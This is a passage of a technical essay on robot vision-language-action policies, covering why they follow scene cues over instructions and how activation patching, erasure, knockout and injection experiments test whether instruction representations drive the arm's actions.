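The following model is illustrative and does not describe any real policy. It reduces the table with two cups to two numbers. Let s = +1 if the scene usually goes with the red cup and s = −1 if it usually goes with the green one. Let i = +1 if the instruction asks for red and i = −1 if it asks for green. In training, s and i are always equal, and both values are equally common. The shared representation contains three features:

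h = (3s, i, m), with m = s · i.

The scene has a larger scale than the instruction because it is visually prominent. The match feature m is +1 when scene and instruction agree and −1 when they disagree. The action output is a weighted sum,

â = w₁ · 3s + w₂ · i + w₃ · m,

and training fits it to the demonstrated action, a = s, by gradient descent on the squared error, starting with all weights at zero.

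On the training data i = s and m = 1, so the error is

â − a = (3w₁ + w₂ − 1)s + w₃.

Averaged over the data, the gradients for the three weights are proportional to 3(3w₁ + w₂ − 1), 3w₁ + w₂ − 1 and w₃. Since w₃ starts at zero, its gradient is zero and it stays at zero. The weight w₁ always grows three times as fast as w₂, and learning stops when 3w₁ + w₂ = 1. This gives w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1, so the scene contributes 0.9 · s to the action and the instruction 0.1 · i. The ratio is nine to one because the scene feature has three times the scale and its weight is also three times as large.

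When the user asks for the green cup in a red-cup scene, s = +1 and i = −1. The output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is firmly towards the red cup. A mismatch head that takes the same three numbers as input detects this and every other mismatch without error by using m, which is −1 here.

Many other weights would also fit the training data with zero error. For example, with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, the policy would always follow the instruction. Gradient descent starting from zero converges to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is 0.1 here, compared with 1 for the instruction-following solution. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) proves a similar result for fully connected linear networks with several layers, if their initial weights are vanishingly small.

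Nonlinear networks show a related effect, which *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named gradient starvation. Once a frequent feature explains the labels, little error remains from which to learn a rarer one, even if the rarer one is fully informative. In one experiment, a network trained only on brightened dog pictures and darkened cat pictures classified by brightness alone. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) later connected the effect to gradient descent's tendency to learn simple functions first.

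The toy model is much simpler than a real policy. Its features are fixed, whereas a real policy learns them along with its action output. The toy model also gives m no weight, partly because its actions average zero. If they had a nonzero average, the output could use m as an offset, and a mismatch would then disturb the movement without directing it to the other cup.

### What would make the instruction win

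Changing the toy model shows which kinds of strengthening matter. The table gives the contribution of each cue after training. The last column is the output when the scene favours red but the instruction specifies green, so a negative number means that the output follows the instruction.

| Change to the toy model | Scene | Instruction | Output in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.10 | +0.80 |
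| Match feature m made 100 times larger | 0.90 | 0.10 | +0.80 |
| Instruction made 5 times larger after training, action weights fixed | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| The same, then action weights trained again | 0.79 | 0.21 | +0.59 |
| Instruction 5 times larger from the start | 0.26 | 0.74 | −0.47 |
| Conflicts added, with the requested action as target | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Conflicts added, with zero action as target | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
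| Conflicts added, with the scene's usual action as target | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Because m is constant in the action data, the action loss does not train the policy to use it, and making m larger has no effect on the arm's choice. An auxiliary loss could therefore make the match feature dominate the representation, and make the head extremely reliable, without changing which cup the arm takes.

Amplifying the instruction helps, but with the action weights fixed, the instruction outweighs the scene only if it is amplified more than ninefold, because 0.9 − 0.1g is negative only when g is above 9. Such amplification would also distort ordinary behaviour, since a ninefold increase would raise the output from 1 to 1.8 when scene and instruction agree. How much auxiliary training amplifies the instruction in real models has to be measured.

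The timing of the increase in scale also matters. At scale 5 from the start, the instruction contributes 25/(9 + 25), or about 0.74, and outweighs the scene. If the same increase comes after the action weights have settled, further training only removes the excess, and the instruction ends up contributing 0.21. A small penalty on large weights would eventually move this second solution to the first, since both have zero error but the first has smaller weights. A strong pretrained language pathway may give the instruction a similar early advantage in a real policy, which would fit Xie and Alanwar's finding that OpenVLA still followed its instructions when a painted square also predicted the task.

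Suppose the action data also include conflicts between the scene and the instruction, with demonstrations of the requested action. A policy can then no longer reach zero error without following the instruction, however large the scene feature is. Training can take a long time to reach that solution, though. If only 1% of the pairs are conflicts, the error that distinguishes the two cues shrinks about 280 times more slowly than the error they share.

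Zero-action targets, like the negatives that Yang and colleagues used in Leap-VLA, also change the policy but do not make it use m. The target is s when the cues agree and 0 when they disagree, which equals (s + i)/2. When the cues disagree, their contributions cancel, so the policy stands still without needing to detect the mismatch. A separate output for "move" or "stop" would need m, because no weighted sum of s and i distinguishes agreement from disagreement.

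### Mislabelled demonstrations

In the last row of the table, the operator takes the red cup but the label names the green one. Training on such a recording pushes the policy to ignore the instruction, because the scene predicts the action better than the label does. If real policies behave like the toy model, removing mislabelled recordings should help most on tasks where the policy has to rely on the label, and help little on ordinary tasks where the scene already determines the action.

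*Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* tested such removal. The researchers gave 30% of LIBERO's demonstrations a wrong task label and tried to find them again. Their method represents each recording as one vector for each camera and one for the robot's state, and compares it with nearby recordings and with the average recording of each task. Each source k yields a probability pₖ(y) for each of C possible tasks, and the method combines them as

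log p(y) = Σₖ rₖ log pₖ(y) + constant, with rₖ = 1 − H(pₖ)/log C,

so a source that cannot tell the tasks apart counts for little. A label that disagrees with the most probable task counts as a mismatch.

The researchers removed the flagged recordings and trained SmolVLA on the rest, with three runs per condition. They also tested it in the Object scenes with instructions for a different object. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

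| Test | Success without removal (%) | Success after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 58.7 [50.6, 66.7] | 77.5 [71.8, 83.2] |
| Spatial | 70.3 [58.3, 82.4] | 76.7 [62.7, 90.6] |
| Long | 51.0 [41.6, 60.4] | 51.2 [39.9, 62.4] |
| Object | 86.2 [75.6, 96.7] | 83.2 [78.6, 87.8] |
| Object scenes, different object requested | 15.0 [6.0, 24.0] | 30.9 [25.8, 36.0] |

The clear gains came on Goal and on the changed requests, where the robot can't work out the right action from the scene alone. The gain on Spatial fits this pattern less well, since LangForce's vision-only model solved 90.2% of that suite, but the intervals are wide enough that the gain could be due to chance. In the Object scenes with changed requests, removal raised the share of trials where the robot grasped the requested object from 28.3% to 41.4%, and cut grasps of the scene's usual object from 40.3% to 14.3%. Ordinary success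 on Object did not improve, so the usual benchmark score would not have shown this change.

The auditing method's accuracy was again a poor guide to how much the policy benefited. On Object, the method ranked mislabelled recordings almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.998. Confident Learning, a standard alternative, ranked them less well (0.932 under one type of noise), but the policies trained on the two methods' selections did equally well on the changed requests, at 30.8%.

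On a real robot, correcting the faulty labels worked better than removing the mislabelled recordings. Average success over four kinds of tabletop task was 73.8% with the faulty labels, 78.8% after removal and 90.0% after correction. Removal lowered success at placing objects from 50% to 40%, probably because it also discarded useful examples of the movement.

### The same competition in trained policies

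In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) studied a setup much like the toy model. They trained policies on two tasks from LIBERO's Spatial suite, each filmed from its own camera angle, so the viewpoint always agreed with the instruction. They then swapped the camera angles between the tasks and counted how often the gripper first closed near the bowl that the viewpoint suggested.

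With the largest difference in viewpoint, π0 performed the viewpoint's task in 99% of the crossed trials and π0.5 in 100%. SmolVLA, trained on the same data, never did, although it completed the instructed task in only 10%. The data alone therefore did not determine whether a policy took the shortcut. The team blocked attention to different inputs and found that the images pushed the action tokens towards the viewpoint's task in early layers. In SmolVLA, the language pushed them back in later layers, but in the policies prone to the shortcut this correction was weak or reversed.

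To compare the two cues, the team measured how far the average action activation moves along the line between the two training cases. Let S_L be the movement when only the instruction changes, and S_V the movement when only the viewpoint changes. Then

language share = |S_L| / (|S_L| + |S_V|).

Changing the instruction moves the original toy model's output by 0.2, and changing the scene moves it by 1.8, so the language share is 0.1 when calculated from the output instead of the activation.

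Gerigk and colleagues then made it harder for the policy to rely on the viewpoint. They trained an auxiliary head to predict the task from the image tokens and reversed the sign of its gradient before passing it to the image pathway, which therefore learned to make the prediction harder. The visual code for the task kept changing during training, so the instruction became the more stable cue. For π0, the shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0%, and success on crossed pairs rose from 0% to 48%, with almost no loss on the original pairs. Linear probes fitted after training could still decode the task from the images, even though the viewpoint no longer determined which bowl the arm approached.

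The method worked less well for π0.5, where one of three training runs kept a shortcut rate of about 90%. The team chose the weight of the auxiliary loss partly by how well it worked on crossed pairs, so the results may overstate what a developer without such a test could achieve. A simpler method penalised attention from the action tokens to the image. It raised the language share above 90% in every model tested, but π0 still followed the viewpoint in 68% of crossed trials, so a large effect of language on the activations did not guarantee control of the behaviour.

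### Instructions that retrieve a habit

Language can also control the action in the wrong way. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tested where the arm went when the instruction named a different object in an unchanged scene. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA still went to the location from the scene's original task. Other policies used the instruction to recall a memorised location, going to where the requested object had been in training even though it was now elsewhere. The training argument applies here too, because if each instruction always comes with the same target position, the policy can achieve a low loss without looking for the object.

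*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports a similar result on Goal, where altered instructions made the policy switch to other demonstrated behaviours, though not always the requested one. In the Object scenes, the policy could pick the wrong target and still follow that target as it moved, so it was using the camera even while carrying out the wrong task.

Removing the instruction is a poor test of what a policy relies on. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), success on Object without a proper prompt was 96.0% for OpenVLA-OFT, 31.6% for π0.5 and 0% for SmolVLA. But SmolVLA followed the scene when the instruction changed in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, so its 0% doesn't show that it depends entirely on its instructions. Like π0, it may act better when it receives a normal sentence. Despite these large differences in behaviour, linear probes could identify the type of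 prompt with over 99% accuracy in every policy that took language.

### Where the connection breaks

An accurate head can sit beside a scene-driven action output for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

The action output may give no weight to the direction the head reads, as with m in the toy model. Making that direction stronger or cleaner would then improve the head without changing the arm's behaviour. Training on new action data in which the right movement depends on the feature could change this.

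Alternatively, the action output may depend on the instruction but give the scene more weight. The attention analysis by Jiang and colleagues is compatible with this, since the instruction tokens contributed only a small part of the action expert's input. An experiment by Fang and colleagues is also compatible. When they increased the instruction's effect on π0.5 by half, the gripper touched the requested object more often. Amplification can help in this case because the instruction already shifts the action in the right direction.

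The information may also be somewhere the action output does not read. In LangForce, the action expert receives only the 64 queries, so a head attached to the ordinary instruction tokens could be accurate using activations that never reach the expert directly. The layer matters too. *APT* distinguishes designs like π0, whose action expert reads every layer of the backbone, from designs like GR00T, whose expert reads only the last. In designs like GR00T, a match that a head finds halfway through the network affects the action only if later layers carry it forward. *APT*'s own design multiplies each layer's features by a learned number between 0 and 1, so training can also reduce a layer's contribution.

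Finally, a mismatch verdict doesn't contain enough information to choose the right action. In the toy model, m = −1 both when the user wants green in a red-cup scene and when the user wants red in a green-cup scene, although the two cases require opposite movements. The policy could recover the request by multiplying m by s, but a weighted sum cannot compute that product. With six objects on the table, ruling out the usual one still leaves five candidates, or about 2.3 bits of uncertainty. A verdict can be used to stop the robot, but picking up the right object also requires information about which object the user named and where it is.

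## Intervening on the shared representation

Swapping the instruction shows which cup the arm takes, but not where in the network the instruction stops affecting the action. To find that point, an experimenter has to change the activations h directly, let the rest of the network run as usual, and observe the action.

### Four operations

Suppose we give the network the same picture twice, with the instruction "pick up the red cup" in run A and "pick up the green cup" in run B. The resulting activations are h_A and h_B.

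The simplest form of activation patching replaces h_A with h_B at one layer. A more selective version transfers only part of the difference:

h′ = h_A + P(h_B − h_A).

The matrix P projects onto one or more chosen directions. For a single direction, given by a unit vector u, P = uuᵀ. The patched activations then have run B's value along u and run A's values in every perpendicular direction.

Erasure gives a component the same value for every input:

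h′ = h − P(h − μ),

where μ is the average activation over many inputs. A linear probe that reads only these directions can then recover nothing.

Attention knockout stops some tokens from reading others. An attention layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V,

where Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values that the layer derives from its tokens, and d is the width of the keys. Setting the entry Mᵢⱼ to −∞ prevents token i from taking in anything from token j, and an entry of 0 leaves that link alone.

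Steering adds a chosen direction at a strength α that the experimenter sets:

h′ = h + αu.

The toy model of the two cups shows how differently these operations can turn out. Its activations are h = (3s, i, m), for scene, instruction and match, and its trained action output is 0.9s + 0.1i, with positive values for the red cup. The mismatch head reads only m. In a scene that favours red, the operations on run A give these results:

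| Operation on run A | Activations | Head's verdict | Action output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 1) | match | +1.0 |
| Patch m from run B | (3, 1, −1) | mismatch | +1.0 |
| Patch everything from run B | (3, −1, −1) | mismatch | +0.8 |
| Erase i | (3, 0, 1) | match | +0.9 |
| Steer i down by 11 | (3, −10, 1) | match | −0.1 |

Only steering sends the arm to the green cup, and it requires an instruction signal ten times larger than any the network produces by itself, so it doesn't test the signal at its natural strength.

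In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict what kind of event would come next in a story that a language model was writing. They then added the probe's direction for social events, which change the relations between characters, to the model's activations at every step of the writing. In OLMo, the share of social events rose or fell as intended at strengths of 16 and 32 times the standard deviation of the activations along that direction. In Gemma, where probes predicted the next event about as well, the same procedure gave no comparable control in a pilot with 30 stories per condition. Probe performance therefore didn't predict which model would respond to steering. The shifts that worked in OLMo were also far outside the normal range, so they don't show what OLMo does with this information at natural strength.

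### Testing a mismatch head

A patching test needs two instructions that the head classifies differently in the same scene. If the head checks instructions against the scene, one instruction has to name an absent object, such as a blue cup, and the right response to it is to stop. If the head checks instructions against the arm's motion, both can be feasible. For example, when the arm is already moving toward the red cup, "red" is a match and "green" is a mismatch, so the experimenter can record which cup the arm takes.

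The experimenter then transfers only the component that the head reads. For a linear head, g(h) = σ(u·h + b), where u now has any length, this means projecting onto the direction of u. The patched activations satisfy

u·h′ = u·h_A + u·(h_B − h_A) = u·h_B,

so the head necessarily gives run B's verdict. For a head with several layers there is no such guarantee, and the experimenter has to confirm that the verdict flips.

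In designs like π0, the action expert reads every layer of the backbone, so the patch also has to start early or cover all of those layers. A patch at layer 12 leaves run A's instruction intact in layers 1 to 11, where the expert can still read it.

Finally, the policy has to run in a closed loop, where each action changes the next camera image. A single forward pass might show that the commands shift by a centimetre, but not whether the gripper closes on a different cup. Activations recorded in advance from run B would soon stop matching the arm's current position. It is cleaner to run the network twice on the current images at every control step, once with each instruction, and patch between the two passes, with both starting from the same noise.

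Two comparisons make the result interpretable. One replaces the patch with a random direction r of equal size,

h′ = h_A + ‖P(h_B − h_A)‖ r,

to check whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect. The other patches the whole layer, to check whether the layer carries anything that can change the choice. The table assumes that the head gave different verdicts in the two unpatched runs.

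| Head after the patch | Action after the patch | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips | Changes as in run B, but not with a random direction | The action output uses this component, or something computed from it |
| Verdict flips | No change, although the whole-layer patch changes it | The action output uses other information from this layer |
| Verdict flips | No change, even with the whole-layer patch | The instruction does not determine the choice here, or it reaches the action by another route |
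| Verdict flips | The arm stalls or moves erratically, also with a random direction | The patch has damaged the policy |
| Verdict stays | Changes as in run B | The patched component affects the action but is not what the head relies on |
| Verdict stays | No change | The patch may simply have missed |

The test works best in a scene where the policy normally follows either instruction. If the arm takes the red cup even when the user asks for green, a patch from the green run has no different choice to transfer. The experimenter could still measure smaller effects on the arm's movement.

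A mismatch verdict doesn't specify which object was requested, so transferring the verdict might make the arm stop or hesitate without sending it to the green cup. A second patch on the component that identifies the requested object would test whether the action output uses that information.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* includes a small experiment of this kind on π0.5, using a linear classifier instead of a trained head. The classifier, applied to the last layer of the action expert, distinguished four tasks from the Goal suite with 71.9% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the 20 coordinates, out of 1,024, that contributed most to this classification with values from another task. On three of five task pairs, the policy still completed its own task every time, and on a fourth it did so in 67% of runs. Replacing all 1,024 coordinates cut success to zero on four of the five pairs.

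This looks like the second row of the table, in which the action output doesn't use the component that the classifier reads. But the researchers also replaced 15 coordinates that they had linked to the direction of movement, and this didn't disrupt the task either. An action output must depend on information about movement in its last layer, so the patches may have been too small to have an effect. Five task pairs are also too few to support a general conclusion.

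### Injecting one task into another

The main experiment in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* replaced far more. The researchers recorded a policy's activations while it successfully performed one task, the source. They then started a different task, the destination, and overwrote its activations with the recording at every step. In π0.5, they overwrote the activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at all 50 positions of the action chunk.

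To score the outcome, they compared the direction of each new action with the actions of both tasks:

Δ = cos(a_injected, a_source) − cos(a_injected, a_destination).

The override rate is the share of comparisons that favour the source, excluding near-ties, where Δ lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The researchers also calculated a version that includes near-ties. The table gives percentages for the five VLAs. X-VLA has about 1 billion parameters and can control several kinds of robot. GR00T N1.5 is an earlier version of GR00T N1.7.

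| Policy | Episodes | Override, near-ties left out | Override, ties counted | Destination task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 2.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4 | 77.9 | 5.0 |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8 | 39.5 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 0.0 |

The rows are only roughly comparable. X-VLA's 99.8% excludes the 60% of its steps that were near-ties, GR00T's 6.7% comes from fewer episodes and uses the gripper's velocity instead of the action vector, and the researchers classified whole episodes for SmolVLA. The result for π0.5 holds across the different measures. In SmolVLA, injection into the action expert gave an override rate of 78.6%, while injection into the vision-language part gave 25.6% and tended to make the arm stall.

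In a 200-episode control, injecting a random direction of the same size didn't make π0.5 perform the source task. Its actions resembled the source more than the destination in 45.5% of episodes, close to the 50% expected by chance. The content of the injected activations was therefore responsible for the override.

The researchers describe the injected activations as a motor program, but the override rate can be high even if the arm doesn't reproduce the source movement in order. When they played back the recorded activations in shuffled order, the override rate for π0.5 stayed between 70% and 87%, depending on the fine-tuned version. Comparing whole gripper paths was a somewhat stricter test than the step-by-step score. Over 338 episodes, 87.0% were closer to the source by gripper path, compared with 98.5% by action direction. On the Long tasks, only 11 of 24 were closer by gripper path.

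The team also tried partial doses, mixing live and recorded activations as (1 − α)h_live + αh_source. At α = 0.25, only 4 of 35 episodes followed the source, but at α = 0.5, 34 did. The effective doses were probably larger than α, because the mixing happened at two successive layers. If the second layer largely passes on its input, about 56% of the live signal remains at α = 0.25 and only 25% at α = 0.5. The switch to following the source would then occur near the point where the two signals are equally strong.

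### A physical arm and a displaced object

The team repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, with a π0.5 fine-tuned on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. In one task the robot puts a plush toy in a bowl, and in another it stacks a gray block on a blue one. When they injected the block task under the plush-toy instruction, the arm performed the block task in 26 of 26 trials. With the tasks swapped, it performed the plush-toy task in 18 of 26 trials. In the remaining eight it also reached for the toy first, but failed to grasp it. Without injection the arm never performed the other task, and when they injected a random direction it did so once in 48 trials.

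The researchers then moved the source object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its gripper, whether or not an object was there. When two blocks were swapped, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong order.

The paper presents this as evidence that the policy's movements are bound to fixed coordinates in the workspace. But a late overwrite would produce this behaviour no matter how the policy normally finds its target, because once all the action tokens' activations in the last layer are replaced, the live camera images and the instruction can no longer influence the output.

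The flow-matching procedure makes the point precise. If the expert predicted the directions v₁, …, v_K during the recording, its K denoising steps from the noise ε_source gave

a_source = ε_source − (1/K) Σ vₖ.

With the recorded activations in place, the network predicts the same directions again, whatever it sees. Starting from new noise, it therefore outputs

a = ε_new − (1/K) Σ vₖ = a_source + (ε_new − ε_source).

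With the original noise, the result is exactly the recorded action. The researchers confirmed this in simulation, and they reused the original noise on the physical arm. With new noise, the errors in two trials were 2.18 and 3.73, for an action of size 1.03. The simulated experiments, however, used new noise, so the injected actions contained this error. The override score was still usable because it compares directions over a whole episode.

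The displaced-object test thus amounts to replaying recorded motor commands. Feeding yesterday's steering commands to a car's wheels would repeat yesterday's turns without showing how the driver chose the route. When π0.5 was given the same task without injection, the arm did reach for the displaced object.

The injection shows that the final activations of the action tokens are enough to produce a particular movement. By that stage the network has already combined the instruction with the scene, so the result doesn't show that an instruction representation controls which target the policy chooses. To show that, the experimenter has to change the instruction's activations at an earlier stage while the policy still receives live camera images.

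### Restoring a missing instruction

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* also includes such an experiment. It starts from how much the policies' success rates fall when the prompt is empty. The table gives the success rates with an empty prompt in percent, with the rate for the correct instruction in brackets.

| Policy | Goal | Object | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 5.8 (92.6) | 31.6 (91.0) | 55.0 (91.0) | 56.6 (86.4) |
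| OpenVLA-OFT | 12.0 (98.0) | 96.0 (100.0) | 58.0 (92.0) | – |
| X-VLA | 10.0 (94.0) | 60.0 (100.0) | 48.0 (98.0) | 28.0 (87.6) |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.0 (97.0) | 70.0 (93.0) | – | 67.0 (83.0) |
| SmolVLA | – | 0.0 (89.2) | – | – |

Every policy tested on Goal performed worst there. The paper concludes that all the models encode the prompt but use it only when the scene doesn't reveal the goal. SmolVLA is an exception, since it failed without a prompt even in the Object scenes.

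The paper's claim about encoding also goes further than its listed probes support. For π0.5, a probe identified the category of the prompt, such as correct, empty or negated, with 99.3% accuracy. For OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T, the listed probes were for identifying the task, which a probe might do from the scene alone. Despite the probe's accuracy on π0.5, the policy did the task in 29 of 30 trials when told not to.

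For the intervention, the team replaced the instruction with meaningless function words of the same length. They then edited only the activations at the instruction's positions, in one layer of the vision-language part, and let the policy run in Goal scenes with several possible tasks. In one version, each position received its average activation under the true instruction. This is a patch at natural strength, and it almost completely restored π0.5's performance:

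| Condition for π0.5 on Goal | Chosen task completed |
|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 of 150 |
| Filler words, no edit | 12 of 150 |
| Filler words, average activations of the true instruction | 137 of 150 |
| Filler words, one added direction | 113 of 150 |
| Filler words, random direction of equal size | 6 of 150 |
| Filler words, edit for another task | 2 of 150 |

The camera images stayed live, so this was not a replay. The activations at the instruction's positions were enough to select one of several tasks, and the policy generated the movements itself. The random-direction control rules out a general effect of disturbing the network. Similar edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T. In GR00T, adding the average difference between the true and filler instructions produced 93 successes in 100 trials, compared with 91 for the true instruction. Editing had little effect in OpenVLA-OFT,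 with 8 successes in 30 trials compared with 6 for filler alone.

These results are strong evidence of causal use, but the setting favours it. The filler words expressed no competing request, and the researchers computed each edit from successful runs of the same task in the same scene. The experiment doesn't show whether a restored instruction could override a familiar scene's association with a different object, as with the green cup. Testing this would require making the same edit in an Object scene, with a feasible request that the policy normally disobeys.

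### Cutting the routes that language can take

Patching tests whether some activations are sufficient for an action, while attention knockout tests whether the policy needs a particular route. Shi and colleagues used knockout on π0.5 and OpenVLA, running 200 episodes per condition in each LIBERO suite.

In π0.5, the instruction can reach the action expert in two ways. The action tokens can read the text tokens directly, or the image tokens can read the text first and pass the information on. The researchers blocked each route alone and both together, in every layer. The table gives success rates in percent.

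| Blocked in π0.5 | Goal | Object | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.0 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 93.5 |
| Action tokens reading text | 96.5 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 39.0 |
| Image and text tokens reading each other | 11.5 | 71.5 | 77.0 | 0.0 |
| Both of these | 10.5 | 46.0 | 70.5 | 71.5 |
| Action tokens reading images | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Preventing π0.5's action tokens from reading the text made almost no difference on three suites. In Goal, the picture doesn't show which of the ten tasks to perform, yet the policy still succeeded 96.5% of the time when its action tokens had no direct access to the text. The instruction must have reached them through the image tokens. This shows that π0.5 does not ignore its instructions, and it contradicts Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the policy's reliance on visual tokens limits the role of language.

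Blocking the exchange between image and text cut success on Goal to 11.5%, close to the 10% expected of a policy that ignores language, even though the action tokens could still attend to the text. One reason may be that the text tokens were computed without access to the image, so the expert received text activations unlike those it was trained on.

OpenVLA has to route language differently because its image tokens come before the instruction and can't attend to it. When Shi and colleagues blocked its action tokens from attending to the text, success fell to 0% on every suite. But this also blocked the fixed question around the instruction, so the drop may reflect the loss of a familiar prompt as well as the loss of the instruction itself.

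The edits in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* fit this account of π0.5. Edits at the instruction's positions worked in layers 2 and 5 of the vision-language part, while a pilot had found no effect in layers 9 and 13. The two studies suggest that information about the instruction passes into the image tokens early, and that the action expert gets it from there. A copy may remain in the text tokens without much further influence on the action. A mismatch head attached to late text tokens could therefore be accurate while relying on a copy that the action expert no longer needs. Nobody appears to have tested this with a trained mismatch head, and the two studies used different fine-tuned versions of π0.5.

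### Why cutting more can restore success

The results for the Long suite are odd. Blocking the exchange between image and text reduced success from 93.5% to 0%, but when the action tokens' access to the text was blocked too, success recovered to 71.5%.

The collapse plausibly occurred because the first cut left the text tokens with unusual activations that disrupted the action expert. The second cut would then have removed this harmful input, so the policy could act on the images alone. In Long, the task can often be inferred from the images, as the success of LangForce's vision-only model on that suite indicates. A lack of instruction information does not explain the collapse, because removing the last route for that information repaired it.

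Another result from Shi and colleagues suggests the source of the problem. π0.5's text tokens include an opening marker and a closing newline. Hiding only these two from the action tokens reduced success on Long from 93.5% to 57.5%, whereas hiding only the instruction reduced it to 86.0%. The expert seems to depend on something in the marker and newline, perhaps a summary of the image. Cutting these tokens off from the image could spoil that summary.

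The explanation doesn't account for the result on Object, where the second cut lowered success from 71.5% to 46.0%, so the action expert still benefited there from reading text tokens that had not seen the image. To test the explanation, an experimenter could keep the first cut and replace the activations of the marker and the newline with their usual averages. If success on Long recovered, the unusual activations would have been the cause.

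With both cuts, the instruction had no obvious route to the action, so this condition is a useful approximation of π0.5 without language. Success was 10.5% on Goal, almost exactly chance, but 70.5% on Spatial and 71.5% on Long. The 0% on Long after the first cut therefore doesn't measure how much those tasks need language.

### Removing information that has a copy elsewhere

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed erasure as a test of whether a model uses what a probe can decode. The method removes a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's activations and measures how the model's behaviour changes. In BERT, an early language model, probing accuracy for a property did not correlate with the property's importance for the model's task.

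To apply the method to a mismatch head, an experimenter would erase the direction that the head reads and then run the policy. If the arm behaves as before, the policy doesn't need that direction, though it may still use it. Suppose the activations contain two copies of the instruction, i₁ and i₂, and the action depends on the sign of i₁ + i₂. Erasing either copy leaves the sign unchanged, so each copy looks unused when tested alone. If both are erased, the action no longer depends on the instruction.

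Robot policies show signs of such redundancy. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Removing a single component linked to a concept had no effect on success in 28% to 92% of cases, depending on the policy. The paper suggests that several components carry each concept.

An experimenter can respond by repeating the erasure until no probe recovers the property. But this may remove dozens of directions, some of which may also carry information the arm needs for ordinary movement. The fair comparison is with a policy that has lost the same number of random directions. Even then, a linear erasure can leave the property intact in a nonlinear form.

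Patching avoids part of this problem. Setting i₁ to the opposite value gives i₁ + i₂ = 0, which leaves the choice undecided and shows that the copy matters. With three copies, changing one would again have no effect on the choice. A negative result for one component is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one, unless patching every place where the information appears also has no effect.

### Activations unlike any seen in training

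Interventions can also push a network into states that it never reaches by itself. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* measured this for the injections into π0.5, using a distance that accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. In layer 16 of the action expert, injected activations were on average 46.9 units from the centre of the normal ones, compared with 18.0 for ordinary activations from held-out runs.

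The researchers reply that random directions were at least as far from normal but didn't make the arm perform the source task. This is a good answer where an intervention makes the robot do something specific and coherent, but it doesn't help explain failures. Random directions also reduced success at the destination task, from 95% to 30% on Goal and from 92% to 0% on Object. A robot's failure to complete its task after an intervention is therefore little evidence of what the changed activations represented.

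Knockout experiments mostly measure such failures. Shi and colleagues defend their experiments by pointing to cuts that did little harm. Hiding the instruction from π0.5's action tokens lowered its score by 1.3 points on average, while hiding the images lowered it by 95.9. This shows that blocking attention isn't always destructive, but the reversal on Long shows that a particular cut can still be destructive for reasons unrelated to the information it was meant to remove. They note that knockout tests whether a route is necessary, and leave tests of sufficiency to future work.

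### Patches that activate an unused route

A patch to a few directions can mislead in a subtler way. Suppose h has two coordinates, x and y. The first distinguishes the instructions, with x = 1 for red and x = −1 for green, but the action output doesn't read it. The second moves the arm but is 0 in both runs. An experimenter patches along the diagonal direction u = (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the runs is (−2, 0), and its projection onto u is

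P(h_B − h_A) = (−1, −1).

The patched activations are (1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1). The patch has changed y, which was the same in both original runs, and the arm moves. Patching both coordinates instead gives (−1, 0), the same activations as run B, and the arm doesn't respond. The first result alone could therefore mislead the experimenter into concluding that the policy uses the instruction along u.

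Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023 in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and called the result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that their definition of an illusion also covers explanations most people would accept as correct. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how the original experiments trained and evaluated their patches. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a genuine component. A network doesn't have to store information along the coordinates a researcher chooses, and a diagonal direction may be the natural unit.

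For a mismatch head, the danger is smaller if the patch direction comes from the head's own weights, because a search for whatever direction moves the arm would favour combinations like the one above. But even a trained head can contain such combinations by accident. If y never varied in the head's training data, training would not have corrected the head's initial weight on y, and a patch along the head's direction would change y too. A whole-layer patch helps to detect this. If patching the head's direction redirects the arm but patching the whole layer doesn't, the first patch has probably created a state that neither instruction produces, though other differences between the runs, which the whole-layer patch also copies, could instead have cancelled the effect.

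## When supervising a head changes what the policy does

Training an auxiliary head can change which object a robot takes, even if the demonstrations stay the same and the head is absent at run time. The strongest evidence comes from Ji and colleagues, who trained small heads to mark the requested object in the camera image. In one policy, this raised success on changed requests from 5.1% to 65.1%. The result doesn't transfer directly to mismatch heads, because these heads locate an object, whereas a mismatch head only indicates whether there is a mismatch. But it shows that an auxiliary loss can affect the part of the network that chooses a target.

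### From a probe to a training loss

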